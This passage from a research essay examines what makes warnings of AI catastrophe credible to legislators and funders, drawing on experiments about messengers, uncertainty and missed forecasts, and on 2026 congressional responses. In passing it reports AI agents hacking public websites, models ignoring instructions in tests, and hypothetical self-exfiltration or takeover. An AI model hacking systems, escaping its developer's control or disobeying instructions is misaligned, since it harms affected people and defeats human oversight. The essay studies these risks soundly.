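Belief in catastrophe may not have much affected participants' support for policies. In the first round, participants supported all six measures that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and liked specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

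### Scientists and journalists

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly varied the message and the messenger. Their 2,142 American participants read either that AI could save energy, that it uses a great deal of energy, or nothing. Half of those who read a text saw it attributed to a scientist, and the other half to a news outlet. All participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

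The message made a large difference, but who delivered it made almost none. The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 points when it came from the news. The positive text raised it by 20 and 21 points, respectively. Of the many other outcomes, the messenger clearly affected only how much people liked the idea of a fridge with AI in it. With so many comparisons, this result could easily be chance.

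The messenger may still matter when the subject is extinction. The journalists in the experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so the evidence came from scientists either way. Neither messenger had an obvious reason to mislead, and readers don't need much trust in a source to accept that data centres use electricity. A warning of extinction from a company that sells AI is harder to believe and gives the audience far more reason to think about the company's motives.

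### Why company leaders are ambiguous witnesses

On November 30, 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay suggesting that Congress require independent audits of AI companies and that the government be able to block the training or release of dangerous systems. The same day, OpenAI's co-founders called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, pointed out that businesses usually fight regulation and concluded, "Maybe we should believe them." Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted their column and added that the companies might just want to protect their position and keep out new competitors.

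President Trump had already treated AI leaders' calls for regulation of their own industry as a reason for suspicion. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a post in which he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, then called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. By contrast, Solender reports that Representative Greg Landsman, a Democrat, thought the case for acting was straightforward because even the industry wanted rules.

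Each reaction depends on whether the listener thinks the warning hurts or helps the speaker. Strict rules would be expensive for AI companies, and talk of extinction could frighten their customers, so executives may be warning against their own interests. The warning may also be advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful, which would attract investors. Or executives may be trying to get rules that suit them. As with the lawyer in the river example, the more a legislator suspects self-serving motives, the weaker the warning is as evidence.

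The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch has published a forceful argument for being suspicious of AI companies' warnings, Kayser-Bril's (2026) *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. It compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which held off regulation by insisting that the evidence of harm was too weak. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, so that present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the companies seem able to control the technology.

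The evidence for this is mostly about conduct and timing. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with existing harms. By September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the extinction warning and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

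This sequence shows that talk of extinction was convenient for the industry, but not that executives planned it. Kayser-Bril thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked than agreed on it in secret. The theory also fits 2023 better than 2026. Companies trying to avoid regulation wouldn't normally ask Congress for a law that allows their products to be blocked, though they might if they expected a law about future catastrophes would burden them less than rules about present harms.

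David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has attacked the executives from the other side, for wanting too much regulation. In September, he asked why companies that wanted to slow down needed the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). After Amodei's November essay, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Audits and risk assessments are largely fixed costs, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If they came to $20 million a year, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and all of it at one that earns $20 million.

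Amodei's essay contains an answer to the question about permission: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. As for small companies, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anybody can download and modify. That is a reason to regulate small developers, but it doesn't lower their compliance costs. Legislators could answer the charge better by writing rules that apply only to the largest companies, as one of the bills before Congress does.

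The charge of regulatory capture is about motives, so it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real. A rule could protect Anthropic from competitors and still prevent a disaster. But a legislator who can't assess the technical argument has to rely on the people making it, and suspecting them of seeking capture is a reason to trust them less.

Executives can make their warnings more believable by making sacrifices to act on them. Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks, a real but small sacrifice for a company in a race. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

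AI executives' conduct has sometimes made them less believable. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports lawmakers' complaints that executives swing between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei to object to "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democrat in the House, said that billionaires can't be trusted to keep people safe. Lawmakers from both parties thus distrusted the executives, Moreno for their alarm and Khanna for their wealth and power.

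Anthropic also confused its audience about what it wanted. It proposed a safety bill that would override state AI laws, although it had generally opposed doing so, and then a senior official backed away from parts of the bill. Administration officials complained that Amodei didn't mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites when he attended a White House meeting in late September. According to Curi, Anthropic replied that it briefed the government once it had finished its reviews, and that it opposes overriding state laws only when there are no rigorous federal ones.

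Curi's quotations can't show how common such views are in Congress, but public distrust is well documented. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies and 91 percent wanted safety guardrails for AI. So most people who distrust the executives evidently support at least some of what the executives are asking for.

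### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had a better claim than any executive to be speaking against self-interest. Coxon announced the resignation from Anthropic on September 8 and, Solender reports, gave up shares by leaving. Coxon had worked there for only four months, so the stake was presumably smaller than a long-serving employee's, but no chief executive had made that sacrifice.

Colleagues backed Coxon almost at once. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, wrote that the company's staff really did believe AI could kill everyone. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) adds that Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less by speaking out than Coxon did. Their agreement still made it harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee, but it is weaker confirmation than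 agreement from outsiders would be, because people who work together tend to share assumptions.

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted an existing bill that would make developers include a kill switch. Senator Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's Republican partner on the kill-switch bill, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

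Others dismissed the warnings. Trump told reporters on September 10 that the danger did not worry him. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, attributed the warnings to fear of data centres and of change, expressed in well-written tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Michael had reasons to discount warnings from Anthropic's people in particular. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and the department was moving its classified work to other suppliers. An audience's relationship with the messenger's employer can matter as much as the messenger's own record.

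On September 12, Amodei called for government oversight of the pace of AI development, and the leaders of the other large AI companies soon supported the idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the four biggest laboratories endorsing slower development within nine hours. From then on, legislators were reacting to the industry's leaders as well as its dissidents.

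In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, calls the fear of extinction overstated, says that companies can regulate themselves, and argues that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The Speaker largely controls which bills the House votes on, and Johnson scheduled only a narrow one about data centres before a six-week recess. His doubts could therefore outweigh the concerns of dozens of members who believe the warnings.

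### What became of the proposals

For about a week, a law looked possible. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within days. The negotiators were considering a duty of care, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

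By September 16, Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later, the senators leading the talks said they had reached a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That same day, AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves, which was close to what Johnson had wanted all along.

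| Proposal | What it would do | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Senate draft | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Talks stalled by September 29 |
| Obernolte and Trahan's bill | Make large developers publish safety plans, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Lacked enough support in mid-September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Set up a federal programme to test advanced AI | Its sponsors pressed for a vote on September 15, but it had not become law by December |
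| Lieu and Moran's bill | Require a kill switch in powerful AI systems | Had not become law by December |
| Sanders and Casar's plan | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Sanders was still calling for both after the elections |
| Special committee on AI | Give one panel responsibility for the subject | House Democratic leaders were undecided in September, and Senator Elissa Slotkin later proposed a joint committee of both chambers |

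Democrats kept proposing plans during the autumn. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers and a separate framework that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed for catastrophic risks. But on December 2, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen still found no new laws and no real enforcement.

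The September warnings may still contribute to a law, though. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. Three House members, including Moran, are forming a caucus on AI safety, and Slotkin would model a joint committee on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology, according to Newsweek.

### Was it the messenger or the incident?

The rush of statements began right after Coxon's post, before the executives spoke. That order could mean that a researcher who gave up money persuaded Congress when rich executives could not, but it also fits other explanations.

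The Hugging Face break-in had been public for weeks when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. Solender quotes them as writing that incidents in which AI agents hacked public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Their letter didn't rely on anybody's resignation. Hawley had also demanded details of the break-in from OpenAI. For these two senators, as in the focus groups, an event seems to have been the more useful evidence.

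Other insiders had spoken up before Coxon that summer. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for ways to slow development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Some of the legislation predated that request. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released their draft by early June (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

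Many of the members who spoke out had wanted to regulate AI before they heard of Coxon. Lieu and Hawley, for example, already had bills, and the resignation gave them a reason to promote their position. A public call for action two months before an election is also weak evidence that a member believed the warning, because members could see that voters were worried.

Most plausibly, the incidents made the danger easier to believe and Coxon's resignation made members talk about it that week. But each might have had little effect without the other. Researchers could test this by giving legislators' aides one of four briefings. The warning would come from either a chief executive or a researcher who had resigned and given up shares, and the briefing would either include or omit an account of the break-in. If aides believed the researcher more than the executive only when the briefing described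 the break-in, the sacrifice would matter mainly to people who already had some reason to worry.

Even then, some people would see the warning as a performance. The conservative website Legal Insurrection responded to the resignation with *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026), and pointed out in the headline that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations.

### How AI becomes a party issue

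In September, the parties had not yet taken clear sides. Trump called the danger a hoax, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected that description, and several other Republicans were working on bills. Some Democrats saw a political opportunity. Senator Chris Murphy told Curi that the party should campaign against the industry's political spending and Trump's closeness to technology billionaires. That might win votes, but it would also give Republicans a reason to treat a warning about AI as a Democratic attack.

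Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what happens when politicians start talking about AI. In late 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy, while a control group read no statement. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition on the subject.

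| Statement | Change in share who wanted politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise, but their results support a narrower claim. The pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to a warning, didn't clearly reduce willingness to sign. The politician had no party, so the experiment can't show what happens when Democrats and Republicans take opposite sides. The statements were also about jobs rather than catastrophe.

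Support can grow without leading to action. The pessimistic statement, for example, made people keener for politicians to intervene but no more willing to sign anything, and only about 3 percent of all participants signed a real petition. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned some of the participants again and found that the effects on policy views had disappeared.

Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed laws on AI. The parties agreed in general terms, with 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Sixty-five percent of all the legislators wanted to start regulating immediately.

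Agreement tended to break down when a bill raised an issue that legislators already disagreed about. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias, which led to an argument about race. After the sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect the software's data, the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.

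Legislators also disagreed about the remedy. Of the Democrats surveyed, 67 percent preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans. A similar disagreement arose in Congress in 2026 over Obernolte and Trahan's bill, which Roll Call reported was unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates because it would override state laws. Those critics already took the danger seriously, so a more believable messenger would not have won their support.

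Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators whom they should listen to about AI. Republicans ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did. Chief executives may still be poor messengers for Republicans, since they didn't move the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups and they annoyed Moreno. Perhaps Republicans value companies' advice mainly when companies advise less regulation. The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so attitudes may have changed, and only about 2 percent of the legislators invited had answered.

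Academics did better across party lines. Both parties ranked them second out of seven groups on AI's ethical and social effects, and two Colorado bills fit this pattern. In 2021, insurance companies and civil rights groups fought over a bill on insurance pricing, no academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill limiting facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. But that bill dealt with schools and the police instead of private insurers, and few companies turned up to oppose it, so the academics may not be why it won Republican votes.

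A professor with no stake in an AI company is hard to accuse of regulatory capture. Republicans might still be suspicious if the warning came with a call for a powerful new federal agency, and Democrats might be if it came with a plan to override state laws.

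## Do stated uncertainty, probabilities and missed predictions cost credibility?

Evan Hubinger estimated the risk of extinction at more than 10 percent within ten years. A legislator might respect a scientist who admits to being unsure, or might wonder how anyone could calculate such a figure. Jacob Coxon said extinction could happen by the end of the decade. If it hasn't happened by 2031, many will remember the warning as a failed prediction, even though Coxon said only that it was possible.

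Experiments suggest that giving a range of numbers reduces trust in a speaker only slightly, and that making a confident claim reduces it more if the claim later proves wrong. Most participants were students or members of the public, and they read about subjects such as unemployment, sea levels, vaccines and icy roads. None of the experiments tested legislators or funders, or used a forecast of extinction.

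### Three ways of being unsure

Someone briefing a legislator about AI can express uncertainty in different ways, and audiences don't treat them alike:

| Kind of uncertainty | What a briefer might say | Effect in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | "I think the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 is between 5 and 20 percent." | Little or no loss of trust in the speaker |
| Something nobody can know | "Nobody can say how a system smarter than people would behave." | Mixed, with some loss of trust in several studies |
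| Disagreement among experts | "Some leading researchers think AI could kill everyone, and others think that's nonsense." | Often lowers belief or support |

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on how ranges affect trust. It reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read an estimate of unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw a range, such as "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

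Across the four online experiments, giving a range hardly changed trust in the source (d = −0.03), while the vaguer sentence lowered it slightly (d = −0.21). The vaguer sentence also lowered trust in the number itself more than a range did (d = −0.55, compared with −0.15). Doubling the width of the range made no clear difference. On the BBC website, readers who saw that unemployment was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested ranges around COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people and again found no effect on trust in the source.

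These ranges were for facts about the present. Statisticians can calculate the likely error in an unemployment survey, but a range of "between 5 and 20 percent" for the chance of an AI catastrophe comes from somebody's judgment. A legislator who asks where that range came from will get a less satisfying answer than one who asks about the survey.

Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested a forecast, which is closer to a warning about AI. They showed 1,174 American adults a prediction that the sea would rise by about four feet in a century, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Adding a best case of one foot and a worst case of seven feet raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. But among people who also read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in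 unpredictable ways", the share was 4.9 points lower than among those who saw only the four-foot estimate.

The exact figures are uncertain because the six groups (three versions of the prediction, each with and without the extra sentence) had only about 200 people each. Differences of less than eight to ten points between them could easily be chance. But the pattern matches the results for unemployment and tigers, where people accepted uncertainty with limits more readily than an open-ended caveat.

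This is awkward for people who warn about AI, because unpredictability is part of their argument. They can't leave it out, but they could put some limits on the uncertainty, for example by reporting how often current systems have ignored instructions in tests.

### When experts disagree

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 publications reporting 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. No experiment found that presenting ranges or probabilities did harm on average across its participants, or that presenting disagreement among experts helped. Admitting gaps in knowledge sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

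One likely reason is that disagreement from other qualified people is evidence that a scientist is wrong, while a range shows only that the scientist can't be precise. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment by Corbett and Durfee in which news stories that mentioned disagreement made climate science seem less certain, and stories that put the findings in context made it seem more certain.

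Gustafson and Rice counted the experiments with significant results, a method that can miss small effects. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) instead averaged effect sizes across 43 articles. It found that disagreement (d = −0.12) and technical uncertainty such as ranges (d = −0.15) slightly weakened people's support for the message but did not change how credible they found it.

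The newest review, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), found no overall effect of stating uncertainty on trust in the speaker. It pooled 28 studies, 23 of which had found no effect. Only seven of the 28 were free of major methodological flaws, and most used invented situations with no real speaker, so a legislator who has known a lobbyist for years may react differently.

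An advocate warning legislators about AI might describe the disagreement among experts in numbers, by saying that half of the AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent or more. This is accurate and makes clear that experts differ, and it may harm the advocate's credibility less than describing two hostile camps. Hiding the dispute would probably be worse, since legislators also meet with the other side.

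Near-unanimous agreement among experts wouldn't persuade everyone either. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment in which Aklin and Urpelainen varied the percentage of experts who agreed about an environmental policy. More agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion.

### When a confident claim proves wrong

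In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 models with more than 6,000 Americans. According to Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), stressing the most alarming projections raised support by 21 percent for using models to guide policy, mainly among people who knew less about science. Kreps and Kriner still advise against this emphasis, because such projections invite a backlash if they prove wrong.

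They also tested attacks on the models. Expected criticism from Republican politicians had no effect, but support for using the models fell by 13 percent when participants read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged them. This fits the earlier evidence that a statement counts for more when it goes against the speaker's side. Criticism from a fellow safety researcher might therefore damage an AI forecast more than criticism from an investor. But a surprising speaker doesn't always help, since Republican governors who broke with their party to support the science didn't raise confidence in it.

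Two influential pandemic models, from Imperial College London and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, greatly exaggerated outcomes such as daily deaths, according to *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*. Some critics objected most strongly to how the modellers had handled uncertainty.

Comparing a projection with what happened can be unfair, though. Imperial College's best-known figure, about 510,000 deaths in Britain, was for an epidemic that nobody acted to slow, and the government then imposed a lockdown. Similarly, if legislators pass an AI safety law and no catastrophe follows, critics can say the danger was never real. Advocates can make that argument harder by repeating the condition every time they give the number, as in "a 10 percent chance if companies carry on as they are".

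In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues tested the effect of overconfidence directly. In November 2020, they asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read that the vaccine was 60 percent effective and that restrictions would end. The other read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that restrictions might end. Both groups then read that the most reliable research put the vaccine's effectiveness nearer to 40 percent.

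At first, the two groups trusted the official equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it ended up lower among people who had heard the firm claim (d = 0.34). The true figure of 40 percent was outside the range of 50 to 70, so the cautious official was also wrong but lost less trust. The range may not fully explain the difference, because the cautious announcement also stated its limits and used words such as "hopefully".

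Dries, McDowell and colleagues found similar protection in *When evidence changes*. The study's 800 participants read that a health authority saw no link between a vaccine and inflammation of the heart muscle, and then that new data had shown one. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at first.

Batteux and colleagues cite comparable research from other fields. After a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters more credible if the forecasters had expressed uncertainty. With geological forecasts, expressing uncertainty made no clear difference to credibility. When financial forecasts failed, investors lost trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty but kept their money in the investment. A legislator might likewise stop listening to a forecaster but still support AI safety.

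### False alarms

A warning can be worth giving even when it will usually turn out to be a false alarm. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made financial sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. The researchers varied how readily a computer program recommended salting to them.

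Under the better rule, which set the threshold at a 20 percent chance, the program recommended salting on 45 of 60 nights, and 29 of those were false alarms. Raising the threshold to 40 percent cut the share of recommendations that were false alarms from 64 to 53 percent, but the program then missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, compared with two at 20 percent.

Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions and their compliance with the advice. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms didn't significantly improve either. In a similar game in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, firm advice to take an unusual precaution worked less well than a stated probability, because false alarms undermined the firm advice more. Giving a probability together with a recommendation had most of the benefits of each.

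The same reasoning applies to AI. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution that prevents it, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1 percent. At a probability just above that, about 999 in every 1,000 warnings would be false alarms. An advocate who asks for action on a 10 percent risk should therefore say that the catastrophe probably won't happen, but that the risk justifies acting anyway. This may be harder to explain to legislators than to players of a road-salting game, who could learn over 60 nights what a 30 percent chance means.

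The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was milder than many officials had feared. That July, the British government published a worst case of 65,000 deaths for planning, and an official review later counted 457. In Switzerland, Adrian Bangerter and colleagues surveyed about 600 people in the spring of 2009 and again a year later. Trust had fallen in almost all the institutions they asked about. The survey can't show that the apparent false alarm caused the drop, since many people were also worried about the vaccine's side effects. But people can easily remember a worst case as a prediction, and critics have little reason to correct them.

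### What one miss does to trust

Bayes' theorem also shows how much a missed prediction should reduce trust in the person who made it. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that firm predictions come true 90 percent of the time from reliable sources and 10 percent of the time from unreliable ones. Unreliable sources' firm predictions then fail nine times as often, so one failure lowers the probability that this source is reliable from 50 percent to 10 percent.

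Now suppose the source says only that an event has a 10 percent chance of happening. If the source is reliable, that figure is correct, and if not, the real chance is 1 percent. The chance that nothing happens is therefore 90 percent if the source is reliable and 99 percent if it is not. These are so close that when nothing happens, the listener's trust in the source falls only from 50 to about 48 percent.

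| What the source predicted | What happened | Trust afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The event will happen | It didn't | 10% |
| The event will happen | It did | 90% |
| A 10 percent chance of the event | It didn't happen | 48% |
| A 10 percent chance of the event | It happened | 91% |
| A 10 percent chance of each of 20 separate events | None happened | 13% |
| A 10 percent chance of each of 20 separate events | Two happened | 95% |

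Twenty-three of these quiet outcomes in a row would damage a source's credibility as much as one failed firm prediction. A source who gives probabilities can still lose trust, but only over a long record.

Real listeners may be less forgiving. Someone who hears that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030 may remember hearing that it would. Others may think that a person who says "10 percent" has chosen a forecast that can't be proved wrong. That criticism is fair for a single forecast, because almost any outcome is compatible with it.

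### Extinction forecasts

In the table, a source who gives an event a 10 percent chance gains a great deal of trust if it happens. A source who forecasts human extinction can't gain trust this way, because no one would survive to see the forecast come true. Anyone judging the forecast will have seen only years without extinction, so even a perfectly accurate forecaster will seem slightly less reliable as time passes.

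The loss should be tiny, however. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10 percent risk is about 1 percent a year. Someone who thought this estimate and a 1 percent risk over the whole decade were equally likely to be right should, after a year without extinction, still give the higher estimate about a 49.8 percent chance of being right. A legislator who says in September 2027 that Hubinger was wrong because everyone is still alive would be making a mistake. But survival also provides almost no evidence that Hubinger's number is better than 1 percent, so the legislator could fairly ask for another reason to believe it.

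A legislator who hears three researchers put the risk of extinction at 1, 10 and 70 percent may conclude that they are guessing. But a number is more precise than saying that AI "could" cause extinction, which covers everything from one chance in a million to near certainty. A legislator can compare 10 percent with other risks and ask what it would take to reduce it. None of the experiments described here compared the two wordings in a warning of extinction, so it is unknown whether giving a number makes people believe the speaker more.

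### Scenarios with dates

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI then kills everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median estimate was 2028. By November 2025, he was saying "around 2030".

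People who knew only the title could easily take the later date as an admission of failure. Some critics called the forecast wrong before its predicted date. In August 2025, David Sacks declared that the "doomer" story of a rapid take-off had been wrong, although *AI 2027* had placed its take-off more than a year after that.

Good forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes. The vaccine experiments suggest that doing so reduces trust less when the original forecast was presented as uncertain. *AI 2027* described its uncertainty in its supporting material, but many people see only the title. A title with a probable range of years, such as 2027 to 2035, would have held up better but attracted fewer readers, so forecasters who want attention are tempted to name a single year.

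Critics can also hold a messenger's missed predictions about other subjects against them. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists. A critic of Hinton's warnings about extinction can cite this mistake without addressing his argument. The mistake is a fair reason to doubt Hinton's dates, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could escape human control.

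### Building a record

Forecasters can earn trust by making predictions that people can check before any catastrophe. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an essay describing how AI might develop each year through 2026. Many readers have since thought it was unusually accurate, which gave them a reason to take his later forecast, *AI 2027*, seriously.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. On the predictions it could measure, progress had been about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that speed, developments the scenario expected two years after publication would take about three. Publishing the comparison probably helped the project's credibility more than silence would have, because readers could see the size and direction of the error, but an assessment by an outside judge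 would have been more convincing.

The most useful intermediate predictions give a probability, a deadline and a test that both sides accept for whether the event happened. For example, a researcher might give a 30 percent chance that an AI system will copy itself onto a computer outside its developer's control by the end of 2027. Forecasters often grade such predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 30 percent forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Averaging the score over many predictions makes it hard for anyone to rely on vague language or one lucky guess.

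A researcher who had publicly given a probability for something like the Hugging Face break-in before it happened would deserve more credit than one who only cited it afterwards, since anyone can explain an event that has already happened.

A good forecasting record supports only part of a warning about extinction. Someone could correctly predict how fast AI learns to hack and still be wrong that it would turn against people. A legislator might reasonably trust that person's forecasts of AI's capabilities but ask for separate evidence that humans would lose control of AI. The record also helps only if the legislator has seen it, so a briefer could bring a page of past predictions and their results. The page should include the misses, because a list without any would look as if someone had chosen the entries afterwards.

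## What persuades funders?

A legislator can respond to a warning about AI with a speech or a vote, but a funder has to decide whether a particular project is a better use of money than the alternatives. Funders make that decision in very different ways, and researchers have mostly studied those who give the least:

| Funder | How they decide | What researchers have studied |
|---|---|---|
| Small donors | Give modest amounts of their own money, often in response to a letter | Field experiments with real donations |
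| Large private donors | Give large amounts of their own money and answer to nobody | Almost nothing, since "large" donors in mail experiments gave $100 or more |
| Foundation staff | Spend someone else's money and justify grants to colleagues or a board | Scores that reviewers gave to past proposals |
| Public grant agencies | Ask experts to score proposals | Past applications, and an experiment in a medical school's similar process |

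No experiment appears to have tested warnings of AI catastrophe on foundation staff or public grant agencies. Research on other causes gives some idea of what might persuade them.

### Scientific evidence in a fundraising letter

Donors usually say they want to support charities that work. In 2007 and 2008, Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that promotes small loans and business training in poor countries, tested whether evidence of success made donors give more. *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2014) analyses the results of 34,673 letters to 21,643 past donors.

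One version of the 2007 letter told the story of Sebastiana, a widow in the Andes with nine children, and ended with her young son running up to hug her. Another began with the same story but ended by reporting that rigorous studies had found the charity's training raised women's profits. The studies were real, and according to J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, women in Peru who were offered credit with training made 16 percent more profit than women who weren't.

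On average, the evidence changed neither how many people gave nor how much. But it seemed to have opposite effects on large and small donors. Among frequent donors who had previously given at least $100, it raised the average donation by $12.98, compared with a typical $92 (counting people who gave nothing as zero). Among frequent donors of smaller amounts, it reduced the share who gave by 1.4 percentage points, from about 27.5 percent.

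*The Effect of Effectiveness* (Wood and Karlan, 2017) describes this as a difference between large and small donors in general. In the 2014 working paper, the difference was clear only among frequent donors, who were probably more likely to open the letter. Across the whole sample, it was small enough to be due to chance.

Karlan and Wood explain the split with a model in which people give for two reasons. Altruistic donors care about what their money achieves, while "warm glow" donors enjoy the act of giving. A donor who gives an amount g and keeps c to spend on other things gets a total satisfaction of

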